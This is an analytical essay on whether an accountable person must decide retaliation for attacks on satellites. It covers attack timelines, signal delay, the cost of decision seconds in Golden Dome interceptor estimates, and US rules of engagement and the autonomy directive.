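# Human responsibility for retaliation in space when decision times are short

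## What retaliation in space means, and where the demand for a responsible person comes from

Retaliation for an attack on a satellite is action that harms the attacker after the attack. It can take place in orbit or elsewhere. A state that loses a satellite might jam one of the attacker's satellites, strike a ground station or impose sanctions. Governments threaten to retaliate because their armed forces depend on satellites for communication, navigation and warning of missile attack. Some attacks unfold in minutes or seconds, which creates pressure to let machines choose the response or carry it out. This pressure conflicts with a demand that an accountable person make the decision.

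There is little direct evidence on how retaliation in space fits with the demand for a responsible person. In conflicts so far, combatants have used only non-destructive means against space systems, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), a yearly survey of open sources. Research on missile defence, nuclear warning and war games fills part of the gap, but none of it reproduces a crisis in orbit.

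### An approach in orbit and the possible answers

In April 2025 the American surveillance satellite USA 271 drifted towards TJS-15, a Chinese satellite in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres. China in Space's *U.S. Spy Satellites Buzz Chinese Spacecraft* reports that the tracking company COMSPOC calculated the two would pass about 33 kilometres apart late on 8 April if neither manoeuvred. Chinese official media say the TJS satellites test communications technology. The Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* notes that observers suspect the series also tests missile-warning sensors, though this suspicion is about the series and not TJS-15 in particular. If it is true of TJS-15, the American satellite was approaching hardware for the system that China, a nuclear-armed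 state, uses to detect incoming missiles.

An approach like this is hard to interpret. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden (2022), in *Mitigating Noncooperative RPOs in Geosynchronous Orbit*, point out that satellites in the belt often pass near one another through natural motion alone. Two satellites several kilometres apart can be extremely difficult to tell apart through a telescope on the ground. On their reading of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, an approach is not illegal either. A state keeps jurisdiction over its own satellite, so nobody else may touch it, but no state can claim the space around a satellite and forbid others to enter it. The United States, Russia and China have all made such approaches.

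Suppose the drifting satellite keeps approaching. The owner of the early-warning satellite can then respond in several ways, which differ in their purpose and in the harm they do.

| Answer | Effect on the other side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Move the satellite away | None | Active defence |
| Watch more closely and protest | None | Warning |
| Put a guardian satellite in the way | None, unless the two collide | Active defence |
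| Jam the approaching satellite's radio link or dazzle its sensors | Reversible | Active defence |
| Destroy the approaching satellite before it can strike | Irreversible | Active defence |
| After an attack, jam another of the attacker's satellites | Reversible | Retaliation |
| After an attack, destroy a satellite or a ground station | Irreversible | Retaliation |

Reversible effects end when the action stops, while irreversible effects, such as a wrecked satellite, remain. Active defence aims to stop an attack that is under way, whereas retaliation responds to an attack already made. The same jammer can serve either purpose, and an opponent may not be able to tell which one its owner intends. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that most of the equipment a guardian satellite could use to protect a nearby satellite could also be used to attack any other, and that only the owner's intention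 separates the two uses.

The well-documented responses are near the top of the table. When the American satellite USA 270 approached two newly launched Chinese satellites, they moved off in opposite directions and one then positioned itself to observe USA 270, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese satellites evade US surveillance probe then stare back*. In late 2017 the Russian satellite Luch stayed near Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian communications satellite, for more than two months and came within 12.5 kilometres of it. The French government protested by publicly calling this espionage, and issued a new space defence strategy the following year.

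The difference between defence and retaliation matters for the human role. A defensive manoeuvre is worthless if it comes too late, but retaliation can still punish the attacker an hour or a week after the attack. The need for speed is therefore mainly a reason to automate defence, and automating retaliation needs further justification.

### The weapons, and two ways to deter their use

A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying a space system, which includes satellites, radio links and ground stations. The Secure World Foundation sorts these weapons into five categories. Direct-ascent weapons are missiles launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Co-orbital weapons are placed in orbit and manoeuvre close to the target before they ram, seize or otherwise interfere with it. Directed-energy weapons, chiefly lasers, can dazzle a sensor briefly or damage it permanently.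 Electronic warfare covers jamming, which overpowers a signal, and spoofing, which imitates one. Cyber weapons attack the computers and networks that run the system.

Destructive weapons create debris that is a problem for everyone. Tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. This gives states a reason to prefer reversible means such as jamming, but these can also do harm. Ten minutes of jamming would leave an early-warning satellite intact, but its owner might need it most during those ten minutes.

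States try to discourage such attacks in two ways. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate. This depends heavily on credibility, meaning how likely the opponent thinks retaliation is. In deterrence by denial, a state makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for example by spreading a service over hundreds of satellites or by defending the important ones.

Klein and Starling Daniels (2026), in *Countering Russian escalation in space*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, rank denial first, reassurance second and imposing costs last as ways to influence Russia's leaders. One of their reasons is that any American action to forestall a Russian attack would be a political decision, and some US policymakers might hold back because of their moral outlook and their understanding of the laws of war. The ranking is a qualitative judgement about one adversary,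 but this reason points to a difficulty with any demand for a human decision, since an opponent may expect that a person who can refuse to retaliate will refuse.

### In the loop, and accountable

Military planners describe a person's role in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. An early-warning satellite under threat could compute an escape manoeuvre and wait for a controller's approval, begin the manoeuvre while the controller could still cancel it, or move and report afterwards. A jammer or an interceptor could work in any of these ways.

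None of these arrangements determines who is accountable for the result. Accountability exists when others can make a named person explain a decision and bear its consequences, and can judge the decision by a known standard and on a usable record. An operator might have twenty seconds to act and a screen that labels an approaching satellite hostile and offers a single response. A human in the loop presses the button, but can explain the decision only by repeating the label. There is no standard for what a careful operator should have doubted, and if nobody stored what the screen displayed, an inquiry has little to work with. The operator can take the blame without being accountable in this sense. Conversely, a commander who set the conditions for a response days earlier might be fully accountable for it without touching a control on the day.

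### The Sandia paper of 2020

By 2020, US policy on autonomous weapons already called for human judgement over the use of force. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Abel and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to deterrence in orbit. Its four authors worked at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons complex, and prepared the paper as a conference poster. They argued that reliable AI would help a country detect and assess threats, making its evasive responses more credible and an attack less likely to succeed. But they added that the more painful a possible response is, the more important it is to ensure accountability for it, which "may require an accountable human-in-the-loop".

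Whether the condition applies depends on how much the response hurts, not on whether AI is involved. The condition draws on a deterrence model in which a threat has to be painful to the attacker and also fit the defender's own principles. These two requirements can conflict, and the accountable person is there to make sure the response meets both. On this reading, a satellite might dodge without human approval, whereas destroying another state's satellite would require somebody who can answer for it.

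The paper gives this requirement little support and doesn't claim to give more. It says that the degree of human interaction with the AI would be critical in real situations, especially for retaliation, but it leaves variations in the human role outside its scope. It instead examines explainability, which is roughly whether a system can present the grounds for its output in terms that people understand. It uses a diagram of causes and feedbacks, without numerical values, to trace four versions of a story in which a satellite of Country A trails a national security satellite of Country B and nobody knows why.

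The four versions differ in how well the AI performs, how easily an enemy can deceive it and how well it explains itself. They also differ in whether a person decides on the manoeuvre, a difference the authors do not discuss. In the version that ends best, a decision maker in Country B chooses a slight change of course after the AI has recommended a plan. In the other three, no decision maker appears between the AI's plan and the manoeuvre, and each ends with weaker deterrence or more escalation. Because the human role changed along with the properties of the AI, readers cannot tell from the stories which of the two made the difference. All four responses are changes of course, so none of the versions covers retaliation, the case in which an accountable person would matter most.

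One of the stories hints at a second reason for requiring an accountable person. In it, a capable but poorly explained AI moves Country B's satellite close to another of Country A's satellites, and Country A stops trailing but raises its alert level. Hayden and colleagues comment that the degree of human involvement would matter for showing that Country B had followed its rules of engagement, the orders on when its military may use force without further permission. An accountable person would then serve outsiders as well as the state's own chain of command. Hayden and colleagues did not test this argument either.

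### Weapons that the United States now acknowledges

In 2020 this was somewhat abstract, because no American official had publicly acknowledged a weapon in orbit. That changed in 2026. General Stephen Whiting heads US Space Command, which is responsible for military operations in space. In his Senate testimony that March, *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, Whiting (2026) called for kinetic and non-kinetic options that are "visible" and "credible". Kinetic weapons physically destroy their target, while non-kinetic ones, such as jammers, interfere with it by other means.

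In August Whiting told an army symposium in Alabama that the country needed "credible, acknowledged, kinetic and non-kinetic fires", according to Breaking Defense's *Joint force needs kinetic and non-kinetic weapons for space war*. The word "acknowledged" matters because a weapon cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it. Whiting gave no examples and did not define "space fires". Whiting's deputy, Lieutenant General Rick Zellman, said that the military now had policy approval for three kinds: jamming from the ground, attacks by one satellite on another, and fires from space towards the ground, the last linked to the interceptors planned for the Golden Dome missile shield. Whiting also asked for more machine-to-machine links to support faster decisions, "on tactically relevant timelines".

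On 14 September, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons" that can defend its forces against hostile action. Asked for details on stage, Meink declined to add anything and said that the phrase had been "very well thought out" (Smith, 2026, *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*). A Space Force spokesperson then told ABC News that the weapons were for offensive and defensive purposes "at the direction of combatant commands", the headquarters that run US military operations (*Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space*, 2026).

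Officials did not disclose what kind of weapons these are or how long they have been in orbit. Aviation Week's *U.S. Has Space Weapons On Orbit Now, Air Force Secretary Says* (2026) noted that Meink did not say whether they are kinetic. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation guessed that Meink might mean jammers, which leave no debris. The spokesperson named a level of command but did not say whether a person must approve each use, which is the central point of the Sandia requirement.

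Existing commitments restrict some weapons and tests, but they do not govern who, or what, may decide to fire a conventional weapon or switch on a jammer. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and the United States has renounced destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles.

### What China and Russia have

The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey covers 13 countries, of which the United States, Russia and China have the most significant counterspace arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's summary, *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Whiting told the Senate that China has anti-satellite missiles, ground-based lasers, jammers and manoeuvrable satellites that could attack others. As a commander asking for money, he has reason to stress the threat, but open sources support parts of his account. *The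 Counterspace Surge* (2026), by the survey's editors, Samson and Brett, describes how the Chinese satellites SJ-21 and SJ-25 repeatedly docked and undocked in 2025, probably to transfer fuel. China has said nothing publicly about it. A satellite that can dock with a friendly satellite could, in principle, also seize an unfriendly one.

Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2021, and the debris endangered the International Space Station. Russia also jams satellite navigation around the Baltic, the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and its satellites have released objects in orbit and then manoeuvred around them. In his testimony, Whiting also accuses Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. The Outer Space Treaty would forbid Russia to place such a weapon in orbit.

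In mid-October 2026, a month after Meink's speech, the Russian military satellite Kosmos 2612 closed in on ICEYE-X36, a US-owned commercial radar satellite in low Earth orbit, which gave the United States an occasion to choose a response. *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* (Novelly, 2026) reported that ICEYE-X36 belongs to a network that has supported Ukraine's military. An image shows the two satellites just over a kilometre apart, and the gap may have shrunk to a few hundred metres, according to *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (Space Scout, 2026). The article calls this the first known close rendezvous with an unwilling target. The Luch episode makes that doubtful, although Luch kept much further from Athena-Fidus. The public US response was verbal. *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless'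 Move With Military Satellite Flyby* (Eckel) reported that officials called the move "deliberately reckless".

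## How much time there is to respond

The response window is the time between the first sign of an attack and the last moment when a given response would still serve its purpose. Different responses to the same attack can have different windows. If a missile is ten minutes away from a satellite, the owner has less than ten minutes to move the satellite but may have months to impose sanctions. Arguments that space leaves no time for a human decision often apply the shorter window to responses that have the longer one.

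### A time budget for six kinds of attack

A response goes through up to six steps. Sensors detect an event. Analysts or software identify it, for instance as a missile launch rather than a satellite launch. Someone attributes it by establishing whether it was an attack and who was behind it. An operator seeks approval, the command travels to the satellite or weapon, and the response takes effect. Some responses can skip a step. For example, a satellite can dodge a missile before anyone knows who fired it, but its owner needs to know that before retaliating.

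Physics largely determines how long an attack in space takes. Reesman and Wilson (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, worked out how orbital mechanics limits an attack. Most of the times below come from their work.

| Attack | Time before it takes effect | Main difficulty for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground at a low satellite | Can be under 10 minutes from launch | Approving and completing an escape in time |
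| Missile from the ground at a geostationary satellite | Can be under 5 hours from launch | Keeping track of the missile and choosing a response |
| Closing satellite | From the far side of the same orbit, 4 hours or more in low orbit and usually days in geostationary orbit; far less once in position | Telling an attack from an inspection |
| Laser | The beam arrives almost at once; the time to do harm depends on its power | No approach to observe |
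| Jamming | As soon as a strong enough signal arrives | Telling jamming from accidental interference |
| Cyberattack | No general figure; it may have to wait for contact with a ground station | Finding out what has happened |

A missile aimed at a satellite in low orbit leaves the defender a little time to respond. In The National Interest's *How Would America Respond if Russia or China Attacked a U.S. Satellite?*, Christopher Bogdan, a retired American general, says the defender has 10 to 15 minutes to observe, interpret, decide and act. Bogdan was by then an executive at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and was promoting its AI software as a way to speed up this process, but his figure is close to Reesman and Wilson's.

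Bogdan did not divide the total into steps, but a rough breakdown is available from missile defence. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, chaired the American Physical Society's study of missile defence. In his seminar talk *Golden Dome*, Lamb (2026) allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to compute the missile's initial path and 30 to determine its type and whether it is attacking. If these steps also took 75 seconds during a ten-minute flight towards a satellite, 525 seconds would remain. Attribution need not take much of that time. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, a missile attack is often easy to attribute because sensors can readily detect the launch.

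Suppose the satellite needs the last five minutes before the missile arrives to get clear. The person approving the escape then has 225 seconds, or just under four minutes, to decide. If the satellite changes its speed by 10 metres per second at the start of the five minutes, it will be about 3 kilometres from its expected position when the missile arrives. Whether that is enough depends on how far the warhead can correct its course. Each further minute of deliberation would reduce the distance by about 600 metres. These numbers are borrowed and serve only as an illustration.

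A missile climbing to geostationary orbit can leave hours to respond, enough time to consult a head of government. China may have tested such a missile. US Strategic Command described one Chinese test launch as following a path "nearly to geosynchronous Earth orbit", although the Secure World Foundation cautions that there is no public proof that China was testing an anti-satellite system.

An attack by satellite usually takes longer. In low orbit, an attacker on the far side of the same orbit needs at least four hours to reach its target if it climbs to a higher, slower orbit and lets the target catch up. Dropping to a lower, faster orbit instead takes about 18 hours, because a stronger push would send the attacker into the atmosphere. In geostationary orbit, the same journey can take several days even if the attacker burns a lot of fuel, and a fast approach is easy to notice.

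An attacker that has matched its target's orbital plane can wait nearby and look harmless. At 10 metres per second, a satellite would take 55 minutes to cross the 33 kilometres predicted between USA 271 and TJS-15. At 100 metres per second, it would take five and a half minutes. In low orbit, two satellites on crossing paths can meet at around 10 kilometres per second, closing the last 100 kilometres in ten seconds. An approach lasting days or weeks can end in an attack lasting minutes or seconds. The target's owner may have no time to deliberate during the attack, but will have had the time before it to decide what should happen if the attacker came closer.

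Lasers, jammers and cyberattacks do not require such an approach. Reesman and Wilson expect them to take effect far faster than attacks by other satellites, but give no times. A laser beam from the ground reaches a satellite 500 kilometres overhead in less than two thousandths of a second, though damage may take longer. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) cites an estimate that a 3-megawatt laser would have to stay on a ballistic missile for 5 to 20 seconds to disable it. That estimate is for a missile in flight and does not indicate how soon a laser would dazzle a satellite's camera.

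A jammer works immediately if its signal matches the frequency, polarisation and strength of the signal it targets. A cyberattack through a ground station affects the satellite only while the station is in contact with it. In either case, the owner may notice nothing until the service fails, when it is too late to prevent the attack but still possible to limit it. Reesman and Wilson add that operators can find it quite difficult to tell intentional jamming from unintentional interference. Some attacks that take effect quickly may therefore need a long investigation before anyone can justly retaliate.

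### Whether signal delay rules out a person

One argument for autonomy in orbit is that signals between a satellite and the ground take too long. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* imagines an American early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit with "mere seconds" to evade an attacker. According to the article, human control in real time is physically impossible, partly because of a "massive light-time delay".

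Geostationary orbit is 35,786 kilometres above the equator and light travels 299,792 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about 0.12 seconds to go straight up or down. Sending a warning down and a command back up takes 0.24 seconds. For a ground station at the edge of the satellite's view, the distance is nearly 42,000 kilometres and the exchange takes 0.28 seconds. If the satellite had ten seconds to escape, the exchange would take less than three per cent of that time. For a satellite 500 kilometres overhead, the exchange takes about three thousandths of a second.

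According to the same article, an operator needs time to see the threat on a screen, analyse the geometry and obtain approval through the chain of command. These steps could easily take more than a few seconds, so the article may be right that nobody could save the satellite in its scenario. But a state can reduce these delays, unlike those set by the speed of light, by improving its software, shortening the chain of approval or putting the person with authority next to the screen.

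Software can automate the analysis and still leave approval to a person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More* describes control software called R2C2, which plans a sequence of manoeuvres and lets an operator compare several cases before pressing a button to send one. The Space Rapid Capabilities Office is developing the software for the US Space Force. Its head, Kelly Hammett, wants to go further and have satellites under attack respond on their own, because of "the speed and scale" of the response required.

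Scale is a stronger reason for automation than signal delay. At the same conference, an official of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, said that automation had helped reduce one crew from about 17 people to three for an entire constellation. Three people could not examine a dozen simultaneous attacks one by one, however fast the signals travelled. Hammett's example was a satellite that detects a threat to itself, so this is an argument about defence.

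The claim about human control does hold when contact is lost. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in one and a half to two hours and is in view of any one ground station for only part of that time. Nobody can command it during the rest of the orbit unless another station or a relay satellite can reach it. A geostationary satellite stays in view of its station, but an enemy can jam the link or attack the station. The delay then becomes practically infinite, as the Space Review article observes. A satellite that can act only on command is defenceless in that situation, which is a good reason to let it dodge by itself.

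Loss of contact is a weak reason to let a satellite retaliate without human approval. The government that owns it may still be in contact with other satellites, jammers on the ground and its diplomats, and can use any of these to carry out a response that a person has approved. It is also hard for the satellite to determine whether an enemy, a faulty antenna or a gap in coverage caused the loss of contact.

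### When each response comes too late

Active defence has to take effect before the weapon strikes, so the decision to use it has to come even earlier. Retaliation for a completed attack has no such deadline, because it cannot save the satellite.

Weapons used to retaliate in space can be slow to reach their targets. The Federation of American Scientists has published a description of an American anti-satellite missile design whose target would generally be in reach within an hour. Commanders were to launch it only on the order of the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the secretary of defense. A satellite sent to attack another might need hours or weeks to get into position. Cutting the time for approval from five minutes to five seconds would barely change when either weapon struck. A long delay may make an opponent less sure that retaliation will come at all, but a few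 seconds are unlikely to decide whether the threat is credible.

Retaliation does have a deadline when the attack continues. If an enemy is disabling satellites one after another, or keeps jamming an early-warning satellite, the owner may want to retaliate quickly to make the enemy stop. Reesman and Wilson compare a collision in orbit to a shot from a sniper's rifle, and electronic and cyber attacks to a machine gun, because an attacker can make many more of them. The harm from waiting depends on what the attacker is likely to hit next. Jamming the jammer would be active defence rather than retaliation, and it is possible for as long as the interference lasts.

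A threat to the means of retaliation can also set a deadline. A state that keeps counterspace weapons in orbit, as the United States now says it does, must expect an enemy to target them. If waiting means losing the weapon, its owner has a reason to use it at once on whatever evidence is available. A state can address this problem with automation or with weapons that survive the attack. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) quotes Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, saying that the planned American missile shield would protect the country's "second strike capability", which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A commander who expects that ability to survive has less reason to retaliate while the attack is still going on.

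Finally, the attacker may cut the communications needed to send the order, or kill the people authorized to give it. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Golden Dome shield's first priorities include defending against "decapitation", a surprise strike on a country's strategic decision-makers. A government cannot know exactly when it will lose its communications or its leaders, so it may feel pressed to act early.

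An attack on an early-warning satellite might also be the start of a nuclear strike. The American Physical Society puts the flight time of an intercontinental missile from North Korea to Boston at about 40 minutes. A president who wanted to order retaliation before impact would have less time than that, because detecting and assessing the attack would take up part of it. The president would still have minutes to decide, whereas the decision to fire an interceptor that has to hit a missile soon after launch must be made within seconds.

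### The price of a person's time in missile defence

Golden Dome, the American missile shield, may include interceptors in low orbit that would have to destroy ballistic missiles before their rocket motors stop burning. Although this is defence rather than retaliation, it is a useful example because engineers can calculate the effect of each second spent on human judgement.

According to Lamb's *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), an abstract for an American Physical Society meeting, the motors of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile typically burn for about 170 seconds, and a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle with a burn of only 150 seconds. The defence probably could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after ignition. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to determine whether the rocket was a missile on an attacking path. If this assessment took 30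 seconds and one interceptor were fired at each missile, the United States would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to defend its contiguous states against a single missile, and 40,000 against ten. Allowing more time to decide would raise these numbers substantially.

So many are necessary because the interceptors circle the Earth and most are in the wrong place at any moment. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, used a model from 1990 to show how time affects the number. They define release time as everything between the missile's launch and the start of the interceptor's burn, including detection, communication and any human decision. For missiles launched from almost the same spot, the model amounts to:

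interceptors needed = missiles × area to patrol ÷ [π × (interceptor speed × (burn time − release time))²]

The expression in square brackets is the area that one interceptor can cover. Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second can reach 280 kilometres if the release time is 30 seconds. If a person takes 15 seconds longer, it can reach only 220 kilometres. The area it covers shrinks by 38 per cent, so the defence needs 62 per cent more interceptors.

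Other studies find a smaller or larger effect, depending mainly on how long the missile's engines burn. A 2025 comparison by the Arms Control Association includes figures from the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress.

| Estimate | Attack | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society | Four liquid-fuel North Korean missiles | 1,600 interceptors with 0 seconds to decide | About 2,200 with 30 seconds |
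| CBO, in the Arms Control Association's comparison | Solid- and liquid-fuel missiles from North Korea or Iran | 1,000 with 0 seconds to decide | 2,000 with 30 seconds |
| Lair and colleagues | Four missiles that burn for 100 seconds | 5,646 with 30 seconds' release time | 9,141 with 45 seconds |
| Lair and colleagues | 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, which burn for 245 seconds | 2,646 with 30 seconds' release time | 2,906 with 45 seconds |

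The rows are not directly comparable because the studies assume different interceptors, and Lair and colleagues include detection in their times. The 100-second missile is hypothetical, and North Korea may not be able to build one now. For the slow Sarmat, Lair and colleagues also count 100 seconds after burnout as useful, and another 15 seconds of delay increases the size of the constellation by only about a tenth.

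Allowing people 30 seconds to decide raises the CBO's estimate of the cost over 20 years from $278 billion to $542 billion, or nearly $9 billion per second. Lair and colleagues, who deliberately assume a very cheap interceptor, estimate that an extra 15 seconds adds about $15 billion to the initial cost in their fast-missile case, or roughly $1 billion per second.

Lair and colleagues also model a release time of 15 seconds, which reduces the fast-missile constellation to 3,830 interceptors but leaves "functionally no decision time". They warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. Lamb likewise argues in the seminar talk that automating decisions to this extent would raise the risk of accidental escalation to nuclear war. The estimate in the talk is about 6,000 interceptors against one missile and 60,000 against ten, based on different assumptions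 about where the missiles might come from and how an enemy might fool the defence. Some missiles leave almost no time for either a person or a machine to decide. One launched from a submarine near the United States might burn for only 100 seconds, and after 75 seconds of detection and assessment the interceptor would have 25 seconds to reach it.

### The dispute over autonomy in Golden Dome

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, accepts automation as necessary for a workable defence. She told an online event in August 2025 that the timelines permitted only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", with no human in or on the loop. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, published the transcript as *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*. In *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous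 battle management, former DOD official says*, Sherman (2025) reported the remarks as a break with the model of generals in bunkers studying wall-sized screens.

Porter argued from the complexity of an attack as well as its speed. He expected a major power to launch many missiles from widely dispersed places, mix them with decoys, jam communications and feed the sensors false data. No command centre would have a complete picture in real time, so machines would themselves have to exchange data in forms suited to machines and match interceptors to targets. Porter conceded that 20 minutes per missile would be plenty of time for a person, but thought it wrong to plan for an attack of only one or two missiles.

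One of Porter's examples does not fully support the general claim. An interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, has less than about seven seconds between its last update from outside and the moment it must find the target itself. Nobody can steer the interceptor during those seconds, but they come after launch, so a person could still have authorised the engagement beforehand. The argument from mass attack is harder to answer, since no group of people could approve hundreds of separate shots in a minute or two.

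Porter expects a major power to attack only if it is confident of success, because it knows that the American "counterpunch" would destroy it. But the timelines in Porter's argument apply to stopping the first attack, and Porter gives no reason why a machine should order the retaliation.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has taken a more flexible position on autonomy. In September 2026 he said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, also see no time for a human decision on each shot. Under Guetlein's approach, a person would still have to decide when to hand over to the machines, and could do so before the first missile is launched. However, the system would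 have the least supervision during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that other senior military leaders also expect AI to have a key role in command and control.

It is still uncertain whether the interceptors will be built. President Trump's order of January 2025 required them, but in April 2026 Guetlein told Congress that the programme would not build them if they proved unaffordable or impossible to produce at scale. By August twelve contractors had passed ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The programme's first large-scale tests concentrated on software and on the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter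 Growing Speed and Maneuverability* says an initial capability will be demonstrated in 2028. Guetlein now plans to connect existing defences by that year and add newer technologies by 2035.

Funding is also in dispute. Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting all of Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In November, Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

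If the United States builds the interceptors, they will also matter for retaliation. The American Physical Society warns that their speed and manoeuvrability would make them potent anti-satellite weapons, possibly able to reach even geostationary orbit. Software designed to fire at missiles without waiting for a person would then control weapons that could also destroy satellites. The short burn of a missile's motor might justify firing automatically at missiles, but it would not justify firing automatically at satellites.

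## Who may order a response now

Two sets of American rules affect whether a machine could respond to an attack on a satellite. Orders to commanders determine who may use force and when, and much of their content is secret. A public Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons determines how such weapons must work and who must approve them. An automatic response that used force would normally have to satisfy both.

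### From the president to the operator

Under US law, the chain of command for military operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commander. For space, the combatant commander is the head of US Space Command. The Space Force trains and equips most of the units involved, but its chief does not command them in operations. Below Space Command, orders pass through subordinate headquarters to a unit and then to an operator at a console. A commander can delegate authority to the next level down or keep it, within limits set by superiors.

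In September 2026, a Space Force spokesperson said that the weapons in orbit were for use "at the direction of combatant commands." That describes one link in the chain of command, but it leaves open whether the head of Space Command may order their use or must first ask the secretary or the president.

Clayton Swope, a space security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *Rethinking Rules of Engagement for Space* that very senior officials have historically kept control over any use of space capabilities beyond routine operations. He says this has made it difficult to fit space into the rules of engagement.

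These rules have two layers. Standing rules apply every day and let commanders at all levels defend their own forces, typically with the minimum immediate action needed to remove a threat. Mission-specific rules apply only once a commander has authority for a particular mission, and they can permit force for purposes other than self-defence. Superiors can also forbid the use of certain weapons, such as nuclear ones, without a specific order. The rules are usually written so that lower-level commanders don't have to make decisions with strategic consequences.

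Swope considers how the standing rules might apply to several incidents. If someone fires an anti-satellite missile at an American military satellite, a commander of space forces could reasonably rely on the standing rules to stop it, even though nobody's life may be at risk. It is more debatable whether the rules allow a response to jamming of satellite navigation, because jamming hampers operations without clearly endangering anyone. It is also unclear whether a commander on the ground could treat a foreign imaging satellite as an imminent threat for supplying data used to target American troops.

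All of these are cases of defence. If Swope's description is right, the standing rules give a commander little basis for retaliation, because a completed attack leaves no immediate threat to remove. To punish the attacker afterwards, the commander would need mission-specific rules that allow it or an order from higher authority. Defence and retaliation are harder to distinguish when the attack is likely to continue, since hitting back may also prevent the next strike.

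Authority over counterspace weapons has stayed so high in the chain of command for several reasons. Satellites support nuclear deterrence, especially through missile warning, so an opponent could misread an attack on one as the start of a larger attack. A satellite's ground stations are spread around the world, so a commander in the Middle East who disables an enemy's satellite may extend the conflict into other commanders' regions. Swope adds that few officers have experience with these weapons.

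This arrangement slows the response. In the earlier example of a missile ten minutes from a low satellite, the person approving the escape had less than four minutes. Operators who needed the secretary of defense's approval could easily spend that long getting the right people on the line. Giving the authority to an officer in the operations centre would save much of that time.

Commanders may already have some authority to order a response. Swope, writing after April 2025, refers to reports that they have received some authority over weapons with reversible effects and recommends further delegation, but does not identify the commanders or the weapons. Lieutenant General Zellman said in August 2026 that the military had policy approval for three kinds of space fires, but the secretary could still hold the authority to order each operation.

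### The directive on autonomous weapons

Rules of engagement govern when people may use force. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) limits what a machine may do for them. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. The January 2023 reissue left its core unchanged, according to the official news report *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

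The directive's central requirement is that the Pentagon design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not define "appropriate" or require people to exercise that judgement at the moment of firing. A commander who studies the situation on Monday and switches on a defensive system for the rest of the week might already have exercised it.

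The phrase "human in the loop" appears neither in the policy section nor among the definitions. The directive classifies weapons mainly by whether a person selects the target:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. They may still track the target and choose the moment to fire, so they come close to having a human in the loop but do not always have one in the strict sense.
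- **Autonomous weapons** can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them.
- **Operator-supervised weapons** are autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, who can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

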